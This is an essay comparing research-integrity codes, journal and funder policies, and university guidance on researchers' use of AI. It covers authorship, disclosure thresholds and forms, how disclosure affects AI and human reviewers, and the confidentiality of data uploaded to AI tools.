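ALLEA's 2023 code covers AI more briefly, but it has more force because EU grant holders must follow it. ALLEA tells researchers not to hide their use of AI or automated tools. It also expects them to include AI tools when they report their methods, and to disclose AI use when they review or assess other people's submissions.

The clause on hiding AI use applies only to concealment, so an author who has an LLM draft an entire paper and says so has not breached it. It is less clear whether an author who fails to mention the tool has done so. "Hiding" suggests intent, and someone who considered the help too minor to report has arguably hidden nothing. The clause also sets no disclosure threshold. Read literally, "automated tools" could include a spelling checker, which nobody expects authors to declare.

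ALLEA's clause on reviewing seems to imply that reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The Commission bases its guidelines on ALLEA's principles but advises reviewers to avoid substantial use. A reviewer who discloses that an LLM drafted their report meets ALLEA's disclosure requirement, though perhaps not its confidentiality requirement, and goes against the Commission's advice.

### COPE and ICMJE

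COPE issued its position on AI in February 2023. According to an anonymous fact sheet, *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, COPE excludes AI systems as authors and holds human authors fully responsible for all content, including the parts AI produced. It also requires authors to state in the materials and methods section which AI tool they used and how.

ICMJE's rules have grown more quickly. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) revised its guidance on scientific misconduct and added a full section on AI to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* starts from the premise that AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is wrong, incomplete or biased, so people have to review it and ensure its accuracy. Authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author. ICMJE's 2024 edition had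 already told reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI and to keep manuscripts out of any system that could not guarantee confidentiality.

ICMJE and COPE differ on where authors should disclose AI use. According to the *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, ICMJE asks authors to disclose it in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, they report research use in the methods section and writing help in the acknowledgements. This division tells readers more than COPE's single location does, because they can check the methods section to see whether a model affected the results without reading about grammar corrections.

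Individual journals add their own rules. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that *JAMA* requires authors to disclose AI use in the acknowledgements, bars AI-made clinical images unless they are part of a formally disclosed research method, and forbids reviewers from entering manuscripts into external AI platforms. Journals are still revising such rules. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a 2 December editorial by the PLOS Medicine Staff Editors, explains changes to that journal's rules on disclosure and AI use.

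### Funders

NIH and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, take nearly opposite views of AI in grant applications. NIH does not consider an application to be the applicant's own ideas if AI substantially developed it. The Humboldt Foundation (2025) welcomes AI as an aid and, for now, does not require applicants to disclose its use. It compares text-generating AI to earlier tools such as word processors and machine translation, and notes how much it helps people whose first language is not English, who make up a large share of the foundation's applicants.

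The Foundation can be relaxed partly because it supports people more than projects, so the proposal is only one part of the application, alongside the applicant's career and publications. It also asks the prospective host to describe how the two came into contact and how the proposal came about, which may reveal how much the applicant contributed. The Foundation's other reason is now weaker. As of December 2025, it had found in a number of tests that AI systems could not independently write a convincing proposal with the originality it looks for. Within a year, models were supplying the main ideas for papers such as the one on minimum spanning trees, so a strong proposal is no longer good evidence of an original applicant.

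The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researcher-led projects across the EU, has written some of the most precise rules for people who evaluate proposals. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) rests on two principles, non-delegation and confidentiality. A reviewer violates non-delegation by having an AI system understand or evaluate a proposal, and violates confidentiality by sending any part of a proposal to an external AI system.

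A reviewer can follow one principle and still breach the other. Running a model on a personal computer with no outside connection keeps the proposal confidential, but the ERC still forbids using the model to summarise the proposal in place of reading it, or to assess its method or novelty. A reviewer who asks ChatGPT only to correct the grammar of a finished report delegates no judgement, but breaches confidentiality if the report contains parts of the proposal.

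The ERC answers several harder cases:

- Reviewers may use AI to search for information about a proposal's topic, but may not paste in its bibliography to see whether it is up to date.
- They may turn their own bullet points into full paragraphs with a secure local tool, provided the tool adds no new judgements. The ERC would prefer to receive the bullet points.
- They may not have AI write a first draft of the review, even if they revise it afterwards.
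- They may not ask AI whether the review has missed anything important, because deciding what matters is part of the evaluation.
- They may upload a proposal to a university's own AI system only if contracts prevent storage, training and unauthorised access. The ban on delegation still applies.

The ban on checking for omissions is the most debatable of these. A reviewer who has read the whole proposal and written an independent assessment is not avoiding the work by asking a secure model about gaps, and the model could find a statistical error the reviewer missed. Most academics in the *Nature* survey cited by Mirończuk accepted this kind of help, though the question concerned manuscripts, not grant proposals. In the ERC's defence, a reviewer who sees a model's list of weaknesses may give those points more weight than they deserve, and it would then be hard to tell whose judgement the review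 expressed.

The ERC is also more permissive than the European Commission about using AI to draft peer review reports. The Commission counts this as substantial use, which reviewers should avoid, and its wording does not distinguish writing the prose from forming the opinion. The ERC allows a secure tool to write the sentences if the reviewer supplied the ideas.

### A national code from China

China's Ministry of Science and Technology covers many of the same points in its *Guidelines for Responsible Research Conduct*, issued in December 2023. Researchers may not list generative AI as a co-author, use it to generate funding applications directly, or include unverified AI-generated references. They must disclose how they used AI and label AI-generated content, especially where it concerns facts or opinions.

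The Ministry also says that other researchers should not normally cite as an original source anything its author has marked as AI-generated, and should explain why if they do. This could stop errors from spreading from one paper to the next, but it also gives authors a reason not to label their text, because labelling it may lose them citations.

### The documents compared

The table shows how six documents address AI specifically. "Duty" means a requirement, including one that takes effect when a journal adopts it. "Advice" means a recommendation, and "silence" means the main provisions on AI do not address the point. In the last column, "duty" means the issuing body provides for a penalty itself, and "advice" means it leaves the penalty to others.

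| Document | Authorship | Disclosure | Verification | Confidentiality | Participant data | Bias | Peer review | Agents | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, living guidelines | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Silence |
| ALLEA, European code | Silence | Duty | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Duty | Silence | Advice |
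| COPE, position on AI | Duty | Duty | Duty | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| ICMJE, recommendations | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty | Silence | Duty | Duty | Silence | Advice |
| NIH, 2025 notice | Duty | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Duty |
| ERC, reviewer rules | Silence | Silence | Duty | Duty | Silence | Silence | Duty | Silence | Silence |

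Where a code does not mention AI, other rules may still apply. ALLEA's general rules on authorship, confidentiality and the treatment of participants apply whatever tools a researcher uses. NIH regulates peer review in other documents. Some gaps also reflect a document's purpose. For example, the ERC has no reason to discuss authorship in rules for reviewers.

Even so, few codes are both broad and enforceable. The Commission's guidelines give advice on every subject in the table, but they are not binding and carry no sanctions. NIH can end a grant, but the AI part of its notice covers only whether the ideas in an application are the applicant's own. The clearest gap is AI agents. Only the Commission addresses them directly, and it began doing so in October 2026, when researchers were already using agents to write and run code. On bias, ICMJE gives only a general instruction to review AI output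 that may be biased.

### What British universities tell their researchers

Most researchers are more likely to learn about these requirements through their employer than through an international code. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026) was commissioned by the UK Committee on Research Integrity. Uttley searched the open internet for policies, strategies and guidance from 44 universities and 23 national bodies, including funders, academies and learned societies, and compared their content as it stood in September 2025.

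At 27 of the 44 universities (61%), the guidance focused on teaching and student assessment rather than research. Twelve (27%) had a policy or guidance specifically for research, and six (14%) helped researchers develop the skills to use AI well, as well as telling them what they may do. One university had a position statement, a strategy, a policy and detailed guidance that fitted together. A larger share of the national bodies, 18 of 23 (78%), had published something on AI in research, but Uttley counted think pieces as well as policies, so this standard was easier to meet.

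The figures probably understate what universities provide. Uttley could not see documents behind staff logins, and warns that institutions without public guidance may still have internal policies. The review is therefore better evidence of what guidance outsiders, such as research participants or collaborators elsewhere, could find than of what was available to staff. Its findings also do not name institutions, so readers cannot check how Uttley classified any particular university.

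Where institutions had guidance, it largely agreed that researchers remain accountable, AI systems cannot be authors, and researchers should openly declare substantive AI use. Institutions warned against putting personal, confidential or unpublished material into public AI tools, and ruled out AI in confidential peer review. They also distrusted AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text. Many institutions (Uttley does not say how many) prohibited detectors outright, partly because they may wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers. Some universities also provided secure AI systems, or lists of approved tools matched to the sensitivity of the data.

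Institutions agreed less on specific instructions than on principles. According to Uttley, some wanted researchers to report the tools, the prompts and the output, while others accepted a brief acknowledgement. Some counted only interpretive or analytical work as substantial use, while others counted any AI-assisted content beyond basic proofreading. They also disagreed on how to cite AI. Some suggested treating a chatbot's answer like personal correspondence, because nobody else can retrieve it. Others compared chatbots to search engines and said they belonged only in the acknowledgements.

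Uttley also found that the universities rarely or never covered the effect of AI on junior research posts and early careers, fair access to training (including for technical staff), or the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. Examples came mostly from science and engineering, and Uttley saw a need for more guidance on archival work, textual analysis and qualitative research, where an AI transcription tool can breach confidentiality or lose cultural nuance. The findings do not mention AI agents.

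### One researcher, several codes

A single researcher may have to follow several of these differing codes at once. For example, a cardiologist at a British university might hold an EU grant, submit a paper to *JAMA*, review for the ERC, and apply for money from both NIH and the Humboldt Foundation. The cardiologist can avoid most trouble by never naming an AI system as an author, checking everything it produces, and keeping confidential material out of public chatbots. None of the documents above conflicts with these practices.

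Disclosure takes more work, but the rules are mostly compatible. If an LLM helped to write the paper and also produced the analysis code, COPE would have the cardiologist report this under methods, ICMJE would split it between methods and acknowledgements, and *JAMA* asks for it in the acknowledgements. The journal's own instructions take precedence, and the European Commission defers to them, but an author can still describe the code under methods as well. For the Humboldt application, a voluntary statement about AI use would follow the Commission's advice without breaking the Foundation's rules.

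Whether the cardiologist may use AI at all is harder to settle, because funders' rules differ. The Humboldt Foundation would accept a proposal that an LLM had helped to draft, but if the cardiologist reused the text for NIH, the agency could decline to consider it. Disclosing the AI use would not help and might give NIH evidence for refusing the proposal. The Commission, by contrast, wants funders to let applicants disclose without being disadvantaged. The safe course is to write every proposal to NIH's standard, but that means giving up help that the Foundation considers legitimate and that matters most to researchers working in a second language.

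The codes also differ on peer review. ALLEA asks for disclosure of AI use, ICMJE has told reviewers to get permission, and the ERC forbids AI assessment whether or not the reviewer discloses it. A cardiologist who neither gives the manuscript to an AI tool nor uses one to assess it complies with all three, but she then follows the ERC's rules even when reviewing for journals that might have allowed more AI use.

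Following the strictest rule does not work when two duties conflict. Some British universities ask researchers to disclose their prompts, and the Commission recommends sharing them where relevant. But if the cardiologist used a secure hospital system to analyse patients' notes, the prompts may contain those notes. Publishing them would then breach confidentiality, while withholding them would make the analysis harder to check. The cardiologist could remove the patient material before publishing the prompts, or replace it with an invented example. Either would protect the patients, but readers could no longer reproduce exactly what the model did.

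No general rule decides which requirement takes precedence in such cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, other requirements come first, while the Royal Irish Academy gives its own code priority over national and international ones, and a journal can reject a paper whatever the author's employer allows. Researchers therefore have to satisfy each body separately, and many are unsure how. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that 74% of researchers in the survey that informed Oxford University Press's revised guidelines were unclear about when to disclose AI use.

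## When must researchers disclose AI use, and in what detail?

Researchers are unsure when to disclose AI use partly because disclosure has several purposes, and each implies a different threshold. Resnik and colleagues give four reasons to disclose the work of AI agents: fair credit, the ability to evaluate and reproduce a study, accountability if something goes wrong, and trust. The same reasons apply to simpler tools.

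If the aim is fair credit, authors should disclose that a model proposed their hypothesis, but they can leave out proofreading, since scientists don't get credit for correct punctuation. If the aim is reproducibility, a laboratory repeating the analysis needs the code, and sometimes the model's version and the prompts, but it doesn't need to know who proposed the hypothesis. Readers judging reliability, and investigators looking into a problem later, need to know about any use that could have introduced an error, including routine ones such as translating interviews.

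The threshold for disclosing AI use to maintain trust is the least stable because it depends on what readers assume. An author who doesn't disclose light rewriting by an LLM misleads readers who believe a person wrote every sentence, but won't mislead them once they expect everyone to polish drafts this way.

Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) are drafting a global standard for disclosure. In *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, they report that respondents to their first consultation debated whether disclosure is for accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all three.

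### Where the rules differ

Most publishers want authors to disclose some uses of AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. The policies typically required authors to report AI-generated text, code, tables, figures or ideas, but not minor help with grammar or style.

Computer science conferences are less consistent. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. Of these, 29 closely followed the policy of one of four professional societies. Two of the societies, AAAI and IEEE, say little more than that authors should disclose any use of AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives examples, including text, graphs, code and data, and tells authors who are unsure about a tool to "err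 on the side of caution". None of the four specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

Language editing causes the most argument. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) abandon their earlier view that authors must disclose AI writing assistance. They now think that the general case for disclosure doesn't hold for this use and that making disclosure compulsory is counterproductive. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues the opposite, that researchers should declare "any and all use" precisely enough for readers to separate the original draft from the AI's changes. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, says publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has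 no clear boundary.

Glynn is right about the boundary, because an LLM asked to improve a paragraph may turn "is associated with" into "leads to", which changes the claim. But search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment now contain AI, so if the exemption ended and researchers had to report any use, nearly every paper would need a disclosure statement and readers would learn very little from it.

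Rules also differ on where the disclosure goes. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) compare two options in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*. Describing AI use in the relevant part of the article keeps it in context but scatters the information. A separate statement is easier to find and compare, but it may become a formality, and it singles AI out from other tools. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires a separate statement for its 2027 edition.

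A compulsory statement removes one ambiguity. When a paper doesn't mention AI use, the authors may have used none, used it trivially, hidden it, or never considered the question. Weaver and colleagues are consulting on whether journals should require a statement even from authors with nothing to report, as many already do for conflicts of interest.

A disclosure requirement does not guarantee a clear statement. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI sections of 160 ICLR submissions for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. None reported using no AI, and some were vague about what the AI had done. For example, "assist with writing this paper" could mean fixing the grammar or writing the whole paper.

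Some people would go further and make authors publish their prompts. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* instead proposes a declaration with three options: no generative AI, copyediting of text that people drafted, or substantive use, which authors would describe. It would require prompt logs only where readers could not otherwise evaluate the results or central arguments. This limit seems sensible, since few readers would benefit from a record of requests to shorten sentences.

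### Resnik and Hosseini's three tiers

The best-known attempt to draw a threshold comes from David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (2025). As Mirończuk summarises it, the scheme has three tiers:

1. **Mandatory:** use that is both intentional and substantial. Use is substantial when the conclusions depend partly on something the AI produced, such as evidence or an analysis, or when the AI has a direct hand in the wording of the paper.
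2. **Optional:** uses whose importance depends on context, such as editing, finding references, brainstorming, and getting feedback on ideas the researcher already has.
3. **Unnecessary:** incidental use, such as accepting a suggested phrase or using a larger system that happens to contain a model.

In many cases, it is clear whether researchers must disclose AI use. For example, they must disclose generating synthetic data with a model, but not using autocomplete in their email.

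Brainstorming is harder to classify. A researcher who asks a model for ten possible topics and rejects them all has little to report. But the main ideas in the minimum spanning tree paper came from a model, and calling that brainstorming would make disclosure optional when readers need it to assign credit. The tiers can cover this case if ideas count as AI output that affects the conclusions, but researchers would then have to disclose much of their successful brainstorming too.

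AI-assisted programming can fall into any of the three tiers. Disclosure is mandatory when an LLM writes the whole statistical analysis, because the model has produced the analysis. Autocompleting a variable name is incidental. Accepting several hundred small completions falls between these cases, because no single completion matters much but the resulting program is mostly the model's work.

Another problem with requiring disclosure only of intentional use is that it can leave out information readers need, even though intention is a good test of whether an author behaved badly. Suppose an interview transcription service adds an AI model without telling its customers. The researcher has not knowingly used AI and deserves no blame for failing to mention it, but the transcripts still contain the model's errors.

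Working researchers rank some of these tasks differently. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, and writing or editing code 2.96. Editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score 3.5 or above and recommending it for those between 2.5 and 3.5. These thresholds would require disclosure of an AI-generated hypothesis but only recommend it for AI-written analysis code, which is roughly the reverse of how Resnik and Hosseini's tiers treat brainstorming and analysis.

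Both rankings can be justified, because a rule should put hypotheses first if it concerns credit and code first if it concerns reliability. The survey also recruited its participants through professional networks and mailing lists. Computer scientists may worry less about code than other researchers do because they are used to testing it.

The same participants' ratings depended on how closely people had supervised the AI. They rose by about half a point on average when the AI took most of the initiative and the author checked its output loosely, and fell by almost as much when the author led and checked closely. A list of tasks alone cannot capture this difference.

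Weaver and colleagues' draft standard, published in July 2026, would require authors to disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how the research was done or to assess its reliability. Many small uses can together require disclosure, as the several hundred completions would. Authors would still have to disclose the use if a person checked the output afterwards. Using AI for spelling, grammar, polishing and formatting is generally exempt if it doesn't change the meaning.

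The draft improves on the tiers by basing disclosure on what the reader needs instead of what the author intended. The author must still guess what a peer would want to know, which varies by field. Weaver and colleagues note that philosophers may regard language editing as substantive, while researchers in other disciplines consider it routine. Their group, supported by COPE, the publishers' association STM and the International Science Council, plans a third round of consultation for late 2026 and early 2027.

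### Forms that help authors disclose

Even when the threshold for disclosure is clear, authors have to remember how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and generated ideas alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether a sentence or idea was theirs or the AI's, especially in the mixed work. A research paper can take a year or more, which leaves more time to forget. To help authors remember, several groups have designed forms that prompt them about AI use one task at a time.

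Kari Weaver's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework adapts the lists that journals use to record each author's contribution. Authors report AI use under headings for stages of the work, such as developing the idea, analysing data and drafting, instead of writing "we used ChatGPT". They use the framework in addition to citing AI output. Weaver has proposed it as the basis of an international standard.

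The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) sorts the tasks that researchers hand over to AI into broad and narrow categories and indicates how much human oversight each requires. Researchers who use it also state that they are fully responsible for the final manuscript. Weaver and Natalia Tsybuliak, one of GAIDeT's developers, are working on the global standard. Its draft lists 18 research tasks, from idea generation to editing.

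Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, a web form that turns authors' answers into an AI disclosure statement they can edit. The form covers six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each, authors choose none, low, medium or high AI support and can add a short note. They also enter the tools and versions, the data they gave the AI, the safeguards they used and how people reviewed the output.

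To test the form, Ahmetoglu and colleagues recruited 31 academics. Each picked a paper they had worked on and wrote a disclosure statement for it unaided. They then completed the DAISY form and could edit the result. The researchers scored each statement on whether it included six items that publishers commonly request: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and who is responsible.

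| | Written unaided | Generated by DAISY | Generated, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items included, out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Average length in characters | 260 | 388 | 388 |
| Said where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Said how much AI was used | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Comfort using the statement, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |

The gain in completeness is large, partly because the form asks for the same items the researchers used to score the statements. All participants also wrote the unaided version first, so some of the improvement could come from a second attempt. The differences in comfort were not statistically significant. One participant said the generated text "sounds like a robot". Seven participants preferred it, nine preferred their own version, and fifteen preferred the edited one.

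One participant's two statements are more persuasive than the averages. The first said that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. After using DAISY, the same person reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and had generated or revised several figures or tables. The first statement alone would have misled readers about how AI was used in the paper. However, nobody checked either statement against what the authors had actually done, so the second may be more complete and still be inaccurate.

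Standard wording can also make it easy to comply without thinking. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement repeated word for word in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026 by unrelated authors. The statement includes the details readers want, but it is unlikely to describe 95 different projects accurately. The AI-text detector Pangram classed it as AI-generated. Forms such as DAISY reduce this risk a little by building the statement from the author's answers, though an author can still fill them in without thinking.

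### One paper under three policies

Suppose a team of historians is studying 10,000 digitised letters from emigrants. ChatGPT suggests the hypothesis that families mention food prices more often in the months before another relative leaves. It then writes the code to test this and polishes the paper's English.

Three publishers would treat these uses differently. According to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, Frontiers requires authors to acknowledge any AI tool, while Sage requires disclosure for generative tools such as ChatGPT but not for assistive ones such as Grammarly. The Open Library of Humanities requires authors to declare "substantial and known uses" that form part of the underlying research, as reported in Research Information's *Open Library of Humanities publishes community-informed AI policy*. Applied to the historians, the rules seem to give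 these results:

| Use | Frontiers | Sage | Open Library of Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the hypothesis | Disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose |
| Writing the analysis code | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Polishing the English | Disclose | Disclose, because the tool was ChatGPT | Probably no need |

Whether authors must disclose this kind of polishing depends on how the rule is worded. If the historians had made the same corrections with Grammarly, Sage would not have required a disclosure, but Frontiers still would have. Sage's rule is easy to apply because authors know which product they used, but the product is a poor guide to what the AI did to the paper. The Open Library of Humanities bases its rule on the role AI played, which is closer to what readers care about but harder for authors to judge.

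The historians could satisfy all three in a few sentences. They would say that the hypothesis came from ChatGPT where they introduce it. In the methods section, they would name the model and version, say that it wrote the code, and report how they tested the code, perhaps by counting mentions of prices by hand in 200 letters. A line in the acknowledgements would disclose the polishing. The statement about the code is the only one that Resnik and Hosseini would clearly require, but the others would take almost no time to write.

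### Oxford University Press changes its rule

Oxford University Press (OUP) revised its rules in September 2026 after a global survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Most respondents supported disclosure, but 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Heaton reports that 36% kept records of their AI use during research, so the rest would have to rely on memory when they submitted a paper. One respondent admitted to making AI use "undetectable" because they did not know what to disclose.

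The survey's analysts sorted respondents into five types. The "frustrated trailblazers", more common among early-career researchers, had benefited most from AI and worried most about the paperwork of disclosing it. The "carefree casuals", more common among later-career researchers, were less likely to keep records. More detailed rules would therefore most burden the early-career researchers who use AI most, and some senior researchers would have few records to draw on for a disclosure statement.

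OUP previously required authors to acknowledge any use of generative AI in their work, according to Enago's *Oxford University Press AI Guidelines*. It now expects them to be transparent about any significant use, in books as well as journal articles, and has added a policy on what to disclose when preparing journal manuscripts. The old rule was burdensome but hard to misunderstand. Authors no longer have to report trivial help, but they must now judge which uses are significant, and two careful authors can disagree about that.

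### Does disclosure count against the author?

In the OUP survey, 44% of researchers feared that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. Some authors may feel that they will be criticized whether or not they use AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that reviewers might mark down a polished manuscript because it comes with an AI disclosure, while a journal might ask why researchers who reported important findings in awkward English had not used AI.

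An early experiment gave researchers some reason to worry about disclosing AI use. In 2023, Niszczota and Conway told 402 American lay participants about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either an LLM or a PhD student. Mirończuk reports that participants considered delegating to the LLM less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects, and expected less accurate and lower-quality work. They were not told how anyone had checked the output. The experiment also didn't compare the same paper with and without a disclosure of AI use, so it measured what people thought of delegation more than how disclosure affected their opinions.

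Later studies of how people respond to disclosed AI use have mixed results. Leysen and colleagues cite work from 2025 finding that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, and that people known to use AI are seen as less competent. In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, written by an LLM, or edited by an LLM. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the LLM-edited version most often. This suggests that, at least among people who know the technology, uncertainty about a text's origin can do more harm than disclosing it. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, participants did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew where it came from.

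Authors most want to know whether the statement on AI use in a submitted paper changes a reviewer's score, but none of these studies tests this. Leysen and colleagues know of no such study with human reviewers. They ran one with AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use alongside people.

One study took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027 and made several versions of each, changing only the AI-use section. The statements ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, code and research, to an AI agent running the experiments, to an AI doing everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews, scoring the papers from 0 to 10.

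The researchers found no detectable penalty for disclosing ordinary AI help with writing, code or research. Average scores were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than with a statement that no AI was used. When the statement disclosed the use of an AI agent, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered its scores the most, by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six gave lower scores when the statement said that AI had done all the work, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

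A half-point penalty can matter when a conference accepts about a quarter of its papers. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decides which papers to accept and only one author discloses using an agent. A second review would reject some accepted papers even without a disclosure. Among the reviewers with a significant penalty for disclosure, disclosing raised the rejection rate for otherwise accepted papers 8 to 18 percentage points above that baseline.

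The reassuring result is tentative because, to save money, Leysen and colleagues did not test Argon or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the statements about code and research help. Those were two of the three reviewers that penalised agent use. The study also used only one wording for each level of AI use, and its statement about the agent was blunter than most that real authors write. Even so, the pattern gives authors a bad incentive. They can apparently admit to polishing without being penalised, and have the most to gain from understating the work of an agent, which readers have the most reason to know about.

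Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who is more suspicious of experiments that an AI planned and ran should examine the code and data. That suspicion may be reasonable and could justify a penalty, but these reviewers lowered the score without checking anything. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep the statement but consider not showing it to AI reviewers.

Others would vary disclosure by audience. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors about all their AI use, and tell readers only about uses that could influence the science. Mohapatra and Pruthi would hide disclosures of language help during review, because they may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. That seems right, since language help has little bearing on whether the results are true. Hiding AI use in the analysis would be harder to justify,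 because human reviewers could use the information to decide which parts of a paper to check.

### Use and judgement

Mirończuk's more basic objection is that a statement such as "I used model X to suggest citations" reports an activity without showing whether the author read the papers, understood them, or could defend the claims they support. A careless researcher and a careful one can truthfully write the same sentence, and a longer statement only adds the author's own claims about safeguards.

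Disclosing AI use is also a poor guide to whether a study is open in other ways. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, a study of preprints, found that an AI disclosure was not a reliable sign that a paper's code or data were shared, even when the disclosure named the tool and described its purpose.

*Disclosure is not documentation* accepts a brief disclosure for spelling, grammar and minor polishing, but recommends a structured record for uses that affect the substance of the work. The record would cover the task, the tool, the kind of input, what the researchers did with the output and how a person verified it. Weaver and colleagues give examples of verification statements. "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" is nearly useless, because nobody can test it. A statement that one named author re-ran every analysis with established scripts and compared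 the results with the raw data is much better, because another researcher can repeat the check.

Such records take time, and some of the people Weaver and colleagues consulted consider them excessive. They are worth the effort mainly where an undetected error would change the conclusions. The historians do not need to log their grammar corrections, but they should report that they compared the code's counts with their own for 200 letters and say how often the two differed. A sceptical reader could then count the same letters and ask them about the differences, although this would not prove that the historians understand the code.

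## What do the codes say about data put into AI tools and data AI produces?

A disclosure statement can't protect an interview transcript that a researcher has already pasted into a chatbot, so researchers need rules on data earlier, when they decide what to give an AI tool and how to use its output. Most of the specific advice covers the data researchers put into these tools. For the data the tools produce, researchers mostly have to rely on the general definitions of fabrication and falsification.

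### What happens to an uploaded file

When someone pastes text into an online chatbot, the text goes to computers that the provider runs or rents, where the model processes it. The provider may keep a copy for days or years, use it to train later models, or let staff or contractors read it, for example while investigating suspected abuse. Even a provider that never trains on customers' files may store them, and a hacker could then steal them or a court could order the provider to hand them over.

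Training is the hardest to reverse because a provider cannot easily remove what a model has learned from a file, even after deleting the file itself. Models also sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

The kind of account matters as much as the model. Terms differ between products and change over time, but the usual pattern is this:

| | Consumer account | Institutional contract | Locally run model |
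|---|---|---|---|
| Where the file goes | The provider's servers | The provider's servers, sometimes in an agreed country | Nowhere outside the institution |
| Retention | The provider's standard terms apply | The contract usually sets a limit | The institution decides |
| Use in training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | The contract usually forbids it | None, unless the institution trains the model itself |
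| Access by the provider | Possible | Possible, within the contract's limits | None |

In its May 2026 guidelines, the European Commission advises researchers to check who manages a tool, where it runs and what privacy options it has. Few researchers can verify the answers, so a university's list of approved tools probably protects data better than advice to read the terms. Local models also carry some risk, because someone has to keep the computer secure and a local program that searches the web may send parts of a file elsewhere.

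### Who can give permission

A secure tool does not give a researcher the right to upload something. That depends on whose material it is.

Authors who send manuscripts or grant applications to a journal or funder could lose credit for an idea if it leaks. Patients and interviewees have more at stake, because they can lose a job or a relationship if their records leak.

With published texts, the problem is copyright. Bjelobaba, Waddington and Perkins (2025), in *Maintaining research integrity in the age of GenAI*, found that many AI systems require users to confirm that they hold the copyright in whatever they upload. A researcher who wants a summary of someone else's journal article usually does not hold it. Copyright law in some countries allows researchers to copy texts for computational analysis, but a researcher who claims copyright they do not hold has still made a false statement to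 the provider.

The codes are least suited to data under community control. An Indigenous community may hold recordings of songs or ceremonies collectively, under rules about who may hear them. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include a community's authority to control such data. The European Commission's advice on personal data relies on individual consent. If everyone on a recording has died, no one can give that consent, and EU data protection law no longer applies to them. The community may still object to a company storing the songs or training a model on them. ALLEA's European code supports that objection by extending its principle of respect to cultural heritage, but it has no specific clause on putting such material into AI tools.

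### ICML's "privacy-compliant" tools

Researchers who are told to use a tool only with "assurances" about the data must judge for themselves which assurances are good enough. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, tried to be more specific in its 2026 rules for reviewers. It barred some reviewers from using LLMs at all and allowed others to give a submission to a "privacy-compliant" LLM for help understanding it, but not for help judging it.

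ICML considers a tool privacy-compliant if it does not use logged data for training and limits how long it keeps data. Its examples are institutional subscriptions, consumer subscriptions whose user has explicitly opted out of training, and models that reviewers host themselves. ICML adds, "We understand that this is an oversimplification."

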